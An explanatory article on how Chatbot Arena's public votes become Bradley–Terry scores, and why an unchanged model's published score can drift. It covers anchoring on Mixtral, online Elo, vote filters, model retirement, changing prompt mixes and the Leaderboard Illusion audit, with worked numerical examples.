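# Drifting baselines in live human-preference leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena

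## How public votes become a model's score

Arena is a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous AI models and vote for the better one. The company that runs it, also called Arena, uses the votes to calculate a score for each model and ranks the models by score on a public leaderboard. Researchers, journalists and the companies whose models are ranked all cite the leaderboard.

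Unlike an exam with fixed questions, a live leaderboard keeps changing. Models join and leave, visitors bring new prompts, and people who have spent a year with better assistants may expect more from an answer than they once did. A model's score can therefore move even if the model stays the same. It is hard to judge how far the scores still measure one stable quality without knowing how they are calculated from votes.

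Chatbot Arena opened in May 2023 as a project of LMSYS, a research collective with roots at the University of California, Berkeley. It moved to its own website in September 2024 (LMSYS, *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena*, 2024) and was called LMArena until 28 January 2026, when the company announced the present name, Arena. At that time the company claimed more than 5 million monthly users in 150 countries. By the middle of the year, its chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, reported totals of more than 82 million votes and 700 million conversations in *$100M in eight months*. Only some of those votes count toward the Text Arena, the leaderboard for ordinary written conversation discussed here. On 22 November 2026, it listed 427 models and 9,241,799 votes (Arena, 2026).

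### From prompt to vote

The basic procedure has hardly changed since the launch post, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023). A visitor types a prompt, and two unnamed models answer it side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation with both or vote immediately. According to an independent explainer, also titled *Chatbot Arena*, the four voting buttons are labeled "Model A is better", "Model B is better", "Tie" and "Both are bad". After the vote, the site reveals the models' names. Each comparison, from prompt to vote, is called a battle.

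The four buttons record more than one kind of judgment. A vote for A or B is a decisive vote, a relative judgment that one answer is better than the other. "Both are bad" is an absolute judgment that neither answer was good enough, and it doesn't record which was less bad.

According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the models' names are revealed count towards the ranking. The site draws a new pair of models after every vote, even when the visitor stays in the same chat. Visitors can also choose two models by name to compare, but those votes don't count towards the leaderboard.

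Arena has had a second source of votes since May 2026. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes an experiment that turns 10% of ordinary one-model chats into battles between two randomly chosen models. In these battles, the visitor picks A, picks B or skips. Arena discards the skips, so these votes include no ties or "both are bad" responses.

Arena's policies partly determine which models face each other. Its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* promises that every battle includes at least one publicly available model and that at least 20% of battles involve only such models. The other battles can include unreleased models, which companies test under code names. Public models typically have equal chances of selection, with adjustments, and Arena retires inaccessible or outdated models. A new model needs at least 1,000 votes to be listed on the leaderboard.

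Arena also excludes some votes from the calculation. In July 2025 it tightened its filter for repeated prompts, which removes about 10% of all votes, and its filter for conversations in which the visitor tries to make a model reveal its name, which removes under 4%. Two months later it began to discard votes from people whose voting patterns look statistically anomalous.

### From votes to strengths

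What remains is a long list of pairs and outcomes. To get from there to one number per model, Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model that gives each competitor a single strength and derives the chance of winning from the difference between two strengths. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to Zermelo in 1929 and to Bradley and Terry in 1952. If model A has strength a and model B has strength b, then

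P(A beats B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

Equal strengths give a probability of one half, and as the difference grows the probability creeps towards one.

The fit is a logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. Each battle becomes a row with one column per model: +1 for A, −1 for B, and 0 for every other model. The outcome is 1 if A won and 0 if B won. The regression finds the model strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Arena can add other columns, such as one for answer length. A tie counts as half a win and half a loss, a rule LMSYS spelled out in its late 2023 *Chatbot Arena* update. Since July 2025, Arena has also weighted each battle in inverse proportion to how often battles of its kind appear, so that popular models do not dominate.

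Strengths in this raw form are small decimals, so Arena stretches them onto the Elo scale familiar from chess. The conversion, as Ascent Stats' *Converting Bradley-Terry model parameters to Elo ratings* sets it out, is

Arena score = (400 / ln 10) × strength + K

where K is an arbitrary constant. The factor has one purpose, which is that a gap of 400 points should mean odds of ten to one. In terms of scores the prediction becomes

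P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) / 400))

Suppose models A and B meet in 100 battles. A wins 50, B wins 30, and 20 are ties. Counting each tie as half a win for each model, A has 60 wins and B has 40, so A's odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. The base-10 logarithm of 1.5 is about 0.176, and multiplying that by 400 gives a gap of about 70 points. The same steps in reverse convert a gap to a win rate: 70 divided by 400 is 0.175, ten to that power is about 1.5, and odds of 1.5 are a win rate of 60%.

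If a model C sits 70 points below B, the formula predicts that A beats C at odds of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, or 69% of the time, even if A and C have never been compared. This lets a leaderboard rank models that shared few battles or none, but multiplying the odds this way is a strong assumption. With 427 models there are 90,951 possible pairings, and Bradley–Terry describes them all with 426 free numbers. Fang and colleagues point out that if visitors preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores could reproduce those preferences.

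Even the gap between two models' scores depends on whether ties are counted. Without the 20 ties in the example, A has 50 wins out of 80, and its lead grows from 70 points to 89. Arena also computes its ranking without ties. In November 2026, that version left out roughly a quarter of the leading models' votes, and the top model led a Google model eight or nine places down by 36 points, compared with 29 in the ordinary table. A "both are bad" vote also judges the two answers together, but the formula can't record that judgment because it uses only the difference between them.

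On the November board, the first model led the second by 7 points, which predicts a 51% win rate for the leader. It led the fifteenth by 34 points, which predicts a win rate of about 55%. Although the scale spans hundreds of points, the leader would drop about ten places if its score drifted down by 30 points while the other models' scores stayed the same. The same drift would move a model in eleventh or fiftieth place down more than forty places, because scores there are closer together.

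The Bradley–Terry fit also assumes that each model's strength is fixed, so the order of the votes makes no difference. For its first months, Chatbot Arena instead used the chess federations' procedure, which updates a rating after every game and gives recent games more weight. LMSYS dropped it because the ratings were unstable and because most AI models, unlike chess players, don't improve with practice. To respect the assumption of fixed strength, LMSYS also began to list dated versions of commercial models separately. This comes closer to the ideal of rating only frozen models, meaning dated snapshots or single releases of open weights. Separate listings address changes in the models but not changes in the voters. The basic formula doesn't include dates, so it treats a vote from 2023 and a vote from 2026 as evidence about the same fixed strength.

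### Why the scale needs an anchor

No number of votes can determine the constant K in the conversion. If every score rises by 100 points, A still leads B by 70, so the predicted win rates don't change and the recorded votes are exactly as probable as before. Votes therefore determine the differences between models' scores but not their overall level.

The level of the scores is a choice, and the model or convention that fixes it is called the anchor. Fang and colleagues name two usual options, which are to make all the strengths sum to zero or to set one model's strength to a given value. Arena's researchers, describing an extended version of their method, say that they normally multiply the coefficients by 400 and add 1,000 (the plain 400 applies when the strengths are in powers of ten). Arena calls this "purely cosmetic". That is true for predictions on any one day, but not for comparisons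 of a model's score on two dates, because the anchor may have moved between them and shifted old models' scores with it.

The sample output in LMArena's *Arena-Rank* software, fitted to a public release of about 140,000 votes, gives Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a score of 1124. On the live board of November 2026, the same model ranked 95th, where scores were around 1440. Most of the difference of more than 300 points comes from where each fit puts its zero, so it does not show that the model improved by that much. The two fits also use different votes and settings, which shifts some gaps between models by tens of points.

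A single anchor works only if battles connect all the models, directly or through chains of common opponents. If two groups of models had no such connection, the votes could not determine the distance between the groups' scores, and each group would need its own anchor.

### Reading intervals and ranks

Each score comes with a confidence interval, a range that allows for chance in which votes came in. LMSYS and then LMArena used to compute it by bootstrapping, which means resampling the votes many times, refitting the scores each time and seeing how much they vary. Since July 2025, a closed-form formula has given nearly the same intervals with far less computing. More votes narrow the range. In a November 2026 version of Arena's table, a model with 84,375 votes had a margin of ±3 points, one with 4,273 votes had ±10, and one with 819 votes had ±21.

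A model's raw rank is its place in the order of scores, with no ties. Arena shows it alongside the rank spread, the range of ranks that the model could hold given the intervals. Arena defines a model's best possible rank as one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. The worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose interval extends above the bottom of its own.

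For example, the leader in the same table scored 1526 ± 10, so its interval ran from 1516 to 1536. Its best rank was 1 because no other model's interval lay wholly above 1536. Only the second model, at 1522 ± 5, and the third, at 1511 ± 6, also had intervals extending above 1516, the third by a single point. The fourth, at 1507 ± 6, reached only 1513, so the leader's worst rank was 3 and its spread was 1–3. Further down, two models shared a score of 1485, but one had almost 44,000 votes and a spread of 13–34, while the other had about 4,000 votes and a spread of 9–50. Arena regards two models as tied when their spreads overlap, and by that standard much of the order near the top is provisional.

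These intervals cover only sampling noise, which is how much the score might differ if the same public had cast another batch of votes on the same mix of prompts. If the public or the prompts change, the true value can fall outside the interval. A million extra votes would only narrow the interval around a score that mixes old and new conditions.

### What outsiders can check

LMArena published Arena-Rank, the code behind all its leaderboards, under a licence that lets anyone use and modify it. With that code and the released votes, outsiders can refit the scores to see how they change when a model is dropped, the anchor is changed or only one month of votes is used. According to the FAQ, the released data include prompts, outcomes and the pairs of models, but not full conversation logs.

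They are only a sample, however. Arena says it releases "a fraction" of its data, and the 140,000 votes in the package's example are about 1.5% of the number behind the November board. Someone outside the company can use them to verify that the arithmetic works as described, but cannot reproduce the current leaderboard vote by vote.

Arena has also released its complete history of published leaderboards since May 2023, with and without the adjustment for style. In that history, the average score of the top five models rises from a little over 1,000 to nearly 1,500. Taken at face value, a gap of almost 500 points would mean that today's leaders beat the leaders of 2023 about seventeen times out of eighteen. The models have obviously improved a great deal, but the gap can be read this way only if the 2023 scores and today's scores are measured from the same zero point.

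### Three baselines that can move

LMSYS ran into the problem within months of the launch. In late 2023, the March version of OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 1201 and the June version 1152, although the March version had been off the site since the end of June. LMSYS offered three possible explanations: the visitors or their prompts might have changed over the summer, the March version had never been compared with the models that arrived later, or people really did prefer it. LMSYS put the March version back online, and its win rates held up over roughly 1,000 new votes. This supports the third explanation, though 1,000 votes is a small sample.

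Sorting out cases like this means keeping three baselines apart, all of which can move under a frozen model.

- **The zero point of the scale.** When the anchor shifts, every score moves by the same amount and no predicted win rate changes, so a fall of this kind is a change of units and carries no information about quality.
- **The pool of rivals and prompts.** A model's single strength averages over whatever opponents and tasks it happened to meet, so a new mix can alter the gaps themselves, and subtracting a constant from every score won't undo that.
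- **The voters' own standard.** Visitors can raise their acceptance threshold, the quality an answer must reach before they regard it as good enough, for both answers at once, in which case the ranking may hold perfectly still while more and more people press "both are bad".

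## Why an unchanged model's published score can fall

An old model can lose points even if voters' preferences and the prompts stay the same and the only change on the site is that new models arrive. On the first version of Chatbot Arena, this was almost certain to happen because of how LMSYS updated the scores.

### The fixed supply of points in online Elo

LMSYS launched the site with online Elo, the chess procedure that adjusts two scores after every game. A copy of the early rating code on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, starts every model at 1000 and uses a step size of 4:

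new score = old score + 4 × (result − predicted result)

The result is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and one half for a tie, and the predicted result is the win probability that the two current scores imply. If both models have a score of 1000, the winner gains 2 points and the loser drops 2. A model 200 points ahead has a predicted result of 0.76, so it gains about 1 point if it wins and drops about 3 if it loses.

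After each vote, one model gains as many points as the other loses, so the average score stays at 1000. A newcomer that is much stronger than the rest also starts at 1000, and the older models lose the points it gains as it climbs.

If two models score 950 and 1050 on a leaderboard whose scores must average 1000, and a third joins that is 200 points stronger than the better one, the scores should settle at about 867, 967 and 1167. These are the only values that give gaps of 100 and 200 points and keep the average at 1000. The new model, which started at 1000, has gained 167 points, and each of the older models has lost 83. The older two are still 100 points apart, and the better one still beats the other 64% of the time.

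LMSYS gave mostly other reasons when it announced the move to Bradley–Terry in December 2023. The existing ratings were unstable, the models' abilities were fixed, and LMSYS had the whole voting record, so it didn't need a procedure that works game by game. It had tried to fix the instability by tuning the step size, but a large step that lets a new model climb quickly also makes every score jumpy. As a stopgap, it shuffled the votes into 1,000 different orders, ran the updates on each and combined the results. This steadied the scores but produced confidence intervals that were too wide.

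Shuffling the votes did not change the fixed supply of points, because the average score is 1000 in any order. Refitting all the votes at once does remove the fixed supply. In the trade-off Arena later described, an online score adapts when conditions change but never settles, while a score from a full refit settles on the models' true strengths if those are fixed.

### Centring and anchoring

With a Bradley–Terry fit, the leaderboard's operator must still choose the level of the scale, and one common choice can again lower an unchanged model's score. If the operator centres the scores on 1000 after every refit, the three models in the example score 867, 967 and 1167, as before. If the operator instead anchors the weakest model at 950, the scores are 950, 1050 and 1250, and both older models keep their scores. The predicted win rate for every pair is the same in both cases.

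Under centring, adding a model that scores d points above the average of the n existing models lowers each of their scores by d / (n + 1). In the example, d is 250 and n is 2, so each older score falls by about 83 points. On a list of 427 models, the same 250-point lead would lower the other scores by about 0.6 points each, too little to notice.

The small drops add up, though, because new models keep arriving and are usually better than the existing average. LMSYS ranked a little over 40 models at the end of 2023. Voters had compared more than 150 by the end of the site's first year, according to *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024). If a centred list grew from 40 models to 427, and the newcomers were on average 200 points stronger than the original 40, each original model's score would fall by about 181 points. Newcomers weaker than the existing average would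 raise the original models' scores instead.

TTS Arena, where visitors compare synthetic voices, recalculates its ratings from its entire vote history and centres them around 1500, according to TTS Arena's *Ranking*. An unchanged voice should therefore lose points whenever better-than-average voices join.

A leaderboard's scores can also end up centred without anyone deciding to centre them. For some side projects, Arena added a penalty on large strengths to the regression, partly to guarantee a single solution. Adding a constant to every strength changes the penalty but not the predictions, so the fit settles at the level where the penalty is smallest. That level puts the mean strength at zero if the penalty uses the root of the summed squares, which is the most familiar version, and the median at zero if it uses absolute values. Either way, the zero point depends on which models are included,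 even if the penalty is tiny.

### The anchor behind Arena's scores

LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which covers votes from April to July 2025, gives the clearest account of Arena's own convention. For its graphs of scores over time, the company fixed the score of one model, mixtral-8x7b-instruct-v0.1, at 1114 in every calculation and measured all the others relative to it. Mixtral is an open-weights model, so its weights cannot change without LMArena's knowledge.

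The number 1114 has no special meaning, though it may have been chosen for continuity. On LMSYS's December 2023 table, it would have fallen between Claude 2.1 at 1118 and the June version of GPT-3.5 Turbo at 1112.

The same number appears in copies of Arena tables on a Chinese site, AITNT News (2025). In a table for Chinese prompts, Mixtral has 8,600 votes and a score of 1114 with a margin of ±0.0. Voting could not produce a margin of zero, so Mixtral must be the anchor, with its score fixed in advance. The other models' margins then describe uncertainty about their distance from Mixtral. The site labels Mixtral "Stable", but this is true only because its score is fixed. If voters came to like Mixtral less relative to everything else, its score would stay at 1114 and all the other scores would rise.

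A coding table on AITNT News also lists Mixtral at 1114, which suggests that each category is anchored separately. The February 2024 version of Mistral Large scores about 1179 for Chinese prompts and 1170 for coding, so it leads Mixtral by about 65 points for Chinese prompts and 56 for coding. The lower coding score doesn't mean that it is worse at coding than at Chinese.

It is less clear what sets the level of the live board now. Neither LMArena's announcement of its Arena-Rank package nor the package's introductory page names an anchor. The package's sample output gives Gemini 2.5 Pro a score of 1124. That score can't come from a Mixtral anchor, because Gemini would then be only 10 points ahead of a model from 2023. So the sample uses some other default, and Arena must either set the published board's level separately or pass the package a different setting.

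The scores on the November 2026 board are very unlikely to be centred on 1000. The model in 95th place scored around 1440, so for all 427 scores to average 1000, the remaining 332 models would have to average less than 875. That is hard to believe of a list that includes most of the well-known models of 2024 and 2025. The scores could still be centred on a higher number. Anyone with the full table can test this by checking whether Mixtral's score stays at exactly 1114 over several dates. If it does, the leader's score of 1526 is 412 points above Mixtral's, which gives the leader odds of about eleven to one in a head-to-head vote.

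### Are old models "mathematically guaranteed" to decline?

In May 2026, a chart of Arena's score history prompted public discussion, including a claim that old models are "mathematically guaranteed" to decline. That claim is too strong, but it is a useful corrective to some people's assumption that a falling score means the company behind the model has quietly made it worse.

Adding better-than-average models can lower an unchanged model's score under online Elo with a common starting score, or when scores are centred. It can also lower the model's average win rate, a cruder measure. Suppose there are two models, and the better one wins 64% of its battles. If it wins only 24% against a newcomer and meets both opponents equally often, its average drops to 44%. The Bradley–Terry model is designed largely to correct for this effect by accounting for the strength of each opponent.

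With a fixed anchor, a newcomer's arrival is no longer guaranteed to lower the old models' scores, provided that the Bradley–Terry model correctly describes the votes. The regression fits strengths so that every model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. If a single strength predicts the newcomer's record against each old model, then adding that strength to the existing ones satisfies this condition, and the old strengths stay the same. Real records are noisy, so the old scores will shift a little, but they are as likely to rise as to fall.

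A new model can shift the scores of existing models if its results against them don't fit a single strength. Suppose A and B have split 100 battles evenly and B is the anchor, fixed at 1000, so A also scores 1000. A new model, C, then beats A in 80 of 100 battles but beats B in only 60 of 100. No set of three scores can reproduce all of these results. The best fit lowers A by 49 points, to about 951, because of its results against C. That score implies A would beat B 43% of the time, although they split their battles evenly. If C had instead beaten A 60 times and B 80 times, A would have risen to about 1049.

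A fixed anchor removes the automatic fall caused by a growing list of models, but an unchanged model's score can still rise or fall for other reasons. LMArena says that anchoring makes scores from different periods "comparable". That is fair for the zero point, but LMArena also lists changes in voters' preferences and other factors that move the scores on its anchored graphs.

A score can also fall because the model itself has changed. LMSYS warned in 2023 that companies can alter the models they host without notice. Before it listed dated versions separately, it had pooled the March and June versions of GPT-4 under one name. The June version scored 49 points lower, so the pooled score could have fallen as June votes replaced March votes, even though neither version had deteriorated.

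### Old models across two snapshots

The AITNT tables allow a small check on how much the scores of frozen models move when the anchor stays fixed. There are two copies of the table for Chinese prompts, on pages dated January and February 2025. The tables are probably newer than their pages, because they show ranks as low as 221, and the coding table goes down to 272. A Hugging Face copy of the leaderboard has only 183 ranks, and it dates from about the same time as the later page, since it has Grok 3 at the top. Of the two Chinese-prompt tables, the one with fewer votes for Pixtral Large came first (181, compared with 228 in the other).

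| Model | Earlier copy | Later copy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large (February 2024) | 1178.6 | 1177.9 | −0.6 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 1178.1 | 1177.6 | −0.5 |
| Mistral Medium | 1165.1 | 1164.8 | −0.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B (anchor) | 1114.0 | 1114.0 | 0 |
| Pixtral Large (November 2024) | 1174.0 | 1153.5 | −20.4 |

Mistral Large, a dated snapshot, and Mixtral 8x22B, an open-weights release, are both fixed models. Their scores each fell by about half a point, and the gap between them went from 0.4 points to 0.3. Mistral Medium has no date in its name, so we can be less sure it stayed the same, but its score also barely moved, and Mistral Large's lead over it shrank from 13.5 points to 13.2. With margins of 8 to 11 points on each score, these changes are far too small to interpret. The shared fall is no more informative, because a slight rise in the estimate for Mixtral 8x7B would also lower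 all three.

This is reassuring only over a short period. The first three models had the same number of votes in both copies, to the nearest hundred, so the two fits used almost the same data on them. Two tables this close in time can't show how a frozen model's score changes over several years.

Pixtral Large lost 20 points with just 47 additional votes. Its margin was ±43 in the earlier copy and ±37 in the later one on AITNT News, so chance could easily produce a fall of that size, though a chart without error bars would make it look like a real decline.

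A published score can also fall because it started too high by chance. Companies may test several unreleased variants of a model on Arena before choosing which to make public, and the variant with the best score probably owes a little of it to luck. If five equally strong variants had about 800 votes each, each score would have a margin of error of roughly ±21 points. The best of the five would, on average, score about 12 points above its true strength, and votes collected after its release would tend to bring it down. Under its leaderboard policy, LMArena (2025) marks scores from anonymous testing as "preliminary" until enough fresh votes have come in. It expects these scores to shift as new prompts and votes arrive, and choosing the best-scoring variant would add to that shift.

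### Changing which votes count

Arena refits its scores to the whole record of votes at each update, so revising the rules about which existing votes count can change an old model's score even if no new votes have been collected.

Suppose a model has won 600 of 1,000 battles against opponents who all score 1000. Odds of 600 to 400 give it a score of about 1070. A new filter then removes 100 of those votes, 80 of which the model had won. This leaves it with 520 wins out of 900 and a score of about 1054. If it had won 60 of the removed votes, the same proportion as in the rest, its score would not have changed. A filter shifts a model's score when the removed votes favor the model more or less than the rest do, and the number of votes removed is a poor guide to whether that is the case.

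Arena has changed how it filters its data several times. In July 2025 it introduced a stricter filter that limits the number of votes kept for each of the most frequent 0.5% of prompts. In September it began removing mistaken requests for images from the text data, and in January 2026 it applied its existing filters more consistently across all votes. Arena reported that the January revision changed the rankings only minimally, though models with few votes could move more. It did not publish a table of the score changes, so the claim is hard for outsiders to check.

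Adding votes can have the same effect as removing them. In May 2026, Arena began to count votes from battles it had inserted into ordinary chats. It planned to add the March to May votes from these battles over the following month, and warned that scores might "shift slightly". The battles start mid-conversation, and models turned out to have an advantage when the earlier answers came from the same company's models. Arena added a variable to the regression to adjust for that advantage, and another to adjust for a bias towards the answer on the left.

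A similar effect appeared earlier, in LMArena's 2025 data. After a redesign that May, visitors could continue a conversation after voting, and two new models then received the winning answer as part of their context. About 70% of votes were first votes, and the rest came from these later rounds. LMArena compared scores based on first votes alone with scores based on all votes. Including the later rounds lowered the scores of every Gemini model and of OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-4.1, and raised those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick. The Gemini models' scores fell less when the previous answer had also come from a Gemini model. Both sets of scores covered the same models over the same months, so the differences can't be due to any model getting worse.

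Category scores can also change when LMArena replaces the AI classifier that sorts prompts into categories, as it did in 2025. Only 57% of the prompts that the old classifier labelled as tests of instruction following really were, compared with 89% for the new one. But the new classifier identified only 70% of the genuine cases, down from 89%. The category shrank sharply as a result. A model's instruction-following scores before and after the switch are therefore based on different kinds of prompt, even if visitors typed the same things throughout.

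The most drastic revision so far concerned Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, which joined several Arena leaderboards on 10 June 2026. The next day, according to Doroshenko (2026) in *AI Benchmark Digest*, it scored 1665 on the Code board (98 points ahead of the previous leader), 1495 on the Document board and 1307 on the Vision board. On 12 June the US government applied export controls to the model, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it couldn't verify users' nationality in real time, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. The model returned on 1 July, and Arena (2026) invited visitors to vote on it again.

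On 12 July Arena restricted Fable 5's scores on the Code, Vision, Document and Search boards to votes cast on or after 1 July. The changelog entry doesn't give a reason or show how much the scores changed. The model had returned from suspension on 1 July with new safeguards from Anthropic, so the most likely explanation is that Arena wanted to score the version people could now use. Fable 5 would then be a changed model with the same name, and discarding the earlier votes would be right. The entry does not cover the Text board, although the model had returned there too. If Arena made no separate change to that board, Fable 5's text score still combines votes from before and after the suspension.

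## Retired models and changing prompts

The gaps between models' scores can become inaccurate, as can their overall level. This happens to the gaps most easily when Arena retires a model, meaning it stops putting the model into battles. The Bradley–Terry fit combines the retired model's old votes with newer votes on the remaining models. The resulting scores are reliable only if the old comparisons would come out the same way today, and if models that never met share enough opponents for the fit to compare them.

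Suppose X beats Y on 60% of easy prompts and 30% of hard ones. If 80% of the prompts are easy, X wins 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 30% = 54% of their battles, which puts it 28 points above Y. If visitors then bring harder problems, so that only 30% of the prompts are easy, X would win 39% of the battles and score 78 points below Y, although neither model has changed.

If both models stay on the site, new battles gradually correct the gap. Once the second period has as many battles as the first, X is 24 points below Y. But if Arena retires X at the end of the first period, X's old record keeps it 28 points above Y, even though Y would now win 61% of battles between them.

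The error also affects the ranking of models that X never met. If a new model, Z, joins in the second period and splits its battles with Y evenly, Z gets the same score as Y, and X ranks above both. X's rank above Z is inferred from X's battles with Y, which used mostly easy prompts, and Z's battles with Y, which used mostly hard ones. X might well lose to Z today, but no votes compare the two directly.

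A new mix of prompts doesn't always do this. If X beat Y 54% of the time on easy and hard prompts alike, the gap would stay at 28 points whatever visitors asked. The damage therefore depends on how much the models' strengths differ across kinds of prompt, how far the prompts have changed, and how many models have been retired.

### How far the prompts have moved

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a long audit of Chatbot Arena, examined both prompts and model retirement, though it is better known for criticising the private testing of model variants. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. They began the audit after noticing that one of those models appeared in fewer battles than its proprietary rivals.

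Their clearest evidence that the mix of prompts changed is the shift in languages. The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Russian went from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. Chinese rose from 5–7% in 2023 to 16.4% in March 2024, when the site introduced a Chinese leaderboard, but was back at 6.2% by January 2025. The shares of mathematics, coding and longer conversations also grew.

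A shift of this size can change the rankings near the top of the board. Suppose one model beats another on 55% of English prompts and 40% of the rest. It would be about 10 points ahead with the language mix of April 2023, but about 11 points behind with the mix of January 2025. On the November 2026 board, that 21-point swing could move a leading model down several places.

### Counting the retired models

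Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models averaged 10 or fewer battles between 3 March and 23 April 2025. They called these models "silently deprecated" because Arena's public code listed only 47 models as retired. The count includes models that were inactive for any reason. Some companies had switched their models off. Arena also gave extra battles to new models and the top ten, which left few of the limited daily votes for the others.

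However, the paper's numbers don't quite fit together. It reports that 64% of the 205 silently retired models are open, which would be 131 models, but it counts only 124 open models in total (83 with open weights and 41 fully open-source). The breakdown by licence makes more sense if the 205 includes all inactive models, whether or not they are on the official list of retired models. About 168 would then be missing from that list, which is still a lot.

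In the same breakdown, the bias against open models looks smaller than it does from the 64% figure alone. By the paper's count, 80% of proprietary models were inactive, compared with 87.8% of open-weight models and 89% of fully open-source ones. Open models made up 51% of the 243 models and, at those rates, about 53% of the inactive ones. Their share of the unlisted retirements is higher mainly because Arena's official list contained mostly proprietary models.

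In its published reply, Arena did not dispute the count of inactive models, and it promised to make retirement clearer and explicitly mark retired models. It did dispute the open models' share of the leaderboard, which it put at 40.9% and said the paper had put at 8.8%. Most of that disagreement is about what counts as open. The published paper attributes 8.9% of the data to fully open-source models and another 29.7% to open-weight models such as Llama and Gemma, for a total of 38.6%.

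Singh and colleagues and Arena agreed less on how often models should appear. Singh and colleagues found that one Google model and one OpenAI model each appeared in 34% of battles on its busiest day, whereas the peak for Reka, a small startup, was 3.3%. These figures are rough because they come from daily samples of 100 to about 200 battles. Arena replied that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience. That aim is reasonable for a public website, but showing the best models more often leaves fewer battles for updating old comparisons.

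### A simulated retirement

To see what retirement does to the ranking, Singh and colleagues simulated four models, A to D, on two kinds of task. They chose a chance of winning for every pair on each task. If a tie counts as half a win, the first model in each pair had these win rates:

| Pair | First task | Second task |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 45% | 60% |
| A against C | 40% | 60% |
| A against D | 60% | 80% |
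| B against C | 70% | 60% |
| B against D | 90% | 20% |
| C against D | 70% | 10% |

The researchers simulated battles among four models, A to D, on two tasks. B was the strongest model on the first task and D the weakest. On the second task, D easily beat B and C and lost only to A. The first 1,000 battles came mostly from the first task, and in the next 1,000 the mix shifted towards the second. The researchers ran the simulation once with all four models present throughout and once with D retired after the first 1,000 battles, then fitted both sets of results with Chatbot Arena's code. Retiring D lowered the ranks of D and A and raised those of B and C.

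The reason is easier to see if the prompts switch abruptly from the first task to the second instead of shifting gradually. With all four models present throughout, the win rates in the table give the order A, B, D, C, and A leads B by about 9 points. With D absent from the second half, the order is B, A, C, D, and B leads A by about 21 points. This simplified version reproduces the direction of all four changes. B's rating still includes its wins over D on the first task, where it wins nine times out of ten, but not the games it would usually lose to D on the second. A's rating lacks the easy wins it would have had against D on the second task.

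Arena's published reply doesn't discuss this simulation. A separate technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, deals only with private testing.

The simulation shows that retirement can reorder the remaining models, but not how often this happens on the real site. Its conditions are extreme, since B's win rate against D falls from 90% to 20%, a swing of more than 600 points, compared with about 21 in the language example above. Real models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others, so most gaps should move much less than the simulated ones.

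Singh and colleagues treat the ranking without retirement as the true one, which is debatable because it averages over both tasks. On the second task alone, the order would be A, D, B, C. Someone choosing a model for today's prompts would want that order, but even a leaderboard that never retired models wouldn't provide it, because it would still count the old votes.

### Weak links between old and new models

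Retirement could also break the chain of common opponents that puts old and new models on one scale, for example if Arena retired every model from 2023 before the first model of 2024 arrived. A Bradley–Terry fit has a unique, finite answer only if, for every way of dividing the models into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other.

In practice arrivals and departures overlap, so a model from 2023 has met models that lasted into 2024, and some of those have met later ones. But these links may rest on few battles. If two equally strong models meet n times, the standard error of the rating gap between them is about 347/√n points. The 95% margin of error is therefore about ±12 points with 3,000 battles and about ±68 with 100. If a single 100-battle pairing were the only link between two generations of models, every rating gap between the generations would carry at least ±68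 points of uncertainty.

Singh and colleagues tested how sparse comparisons affect rankings by simulating seven models with true scores from 1000 to 1450. Scores fitted to 2,000 battles in which any two models could meet gave the correct order. When the researchers restricted which models could meet, scores fitted to another 2,000 battles misplaced the four weakest. They warn that retiring many models could divide Arena's network of comparisons in the same way, but they don't show that this has happened, and Arena's reply doesn't address the point.

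Deleting all of a model's battles is a harsher test. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, tried this on a Chatbot Arena sample of 57,477 votes and 64 models. They looked for the model whose removal would disturb the ranking most and deleted it along with all its battles, 6.2% of the sample. Twenty-eight of the other models changed places, by as many as 10 ranks. Most of the order still held, since the change in the paper's measure of agreement works out at roughly 30 swaps among 1,953 pairs. Across the paper's datasets, how well connected a model was best predicted how much its removal mattered.

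Oyarhoseini and colleagues present this as a test of retirement, but Arena doesn't delete the battles of the models it retires. In August 2025, it began including battles with unlisted models in its displayed vote totals. It explained that the score calculation already included these battles because they contain information about the listed models and make the scores less noisy. Keeping them also preserves indirect links between models that were never compared directly, but those links may depend on old results that would come out differently now.

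### What reweighting repairs

In 2025, Arena's rules allowed it to retire a model after 3,000 votes if its series had two newer models "and/or" if more than three companies offered strictly better models at the same price or less. Singh and colleagues complained that this wording made decisions impossible to check. Arena's current policy is looser. Arena reserves the right to retire models and lists possible reasons, such as a single newer model in the series, or cheaper and strictly better models from several companies. But it also promises a public list of every model retired from battles, which answers the complaint about silent retirement if Arena keeps the list complete.

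Under the rule, "better" means a higher overall Arena score. A model that does badly on the current mix of prompts is therefore more likely to be retired, and it then has no chance to recover if the mix later shifts in its favour.

Arena's main statistical correction is the reweighting it introduced in July 2025, which gives less weight to common kinds of battle. Suppose model M wins 60% of its battles with P and 50% of its battles with Q, and both opponents score 1000. No single strength for M fits both results, so its score is a compromise. If M has met P 900 times and Q 100 times, it wins 59% overall and scores about 1063. If the two opponents count equally, its average is 55% and its score is about 1035. Reweighting stops Arena's choice of pairings from pulling M's score towards its result against the opponent it met most.

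The repair gives the 100 battles with Q the same total weight as the 900 with P, so a few lucky wins against Q move M's score further than before. Arena reported wider confidence intervals and more tied ranks as a result.

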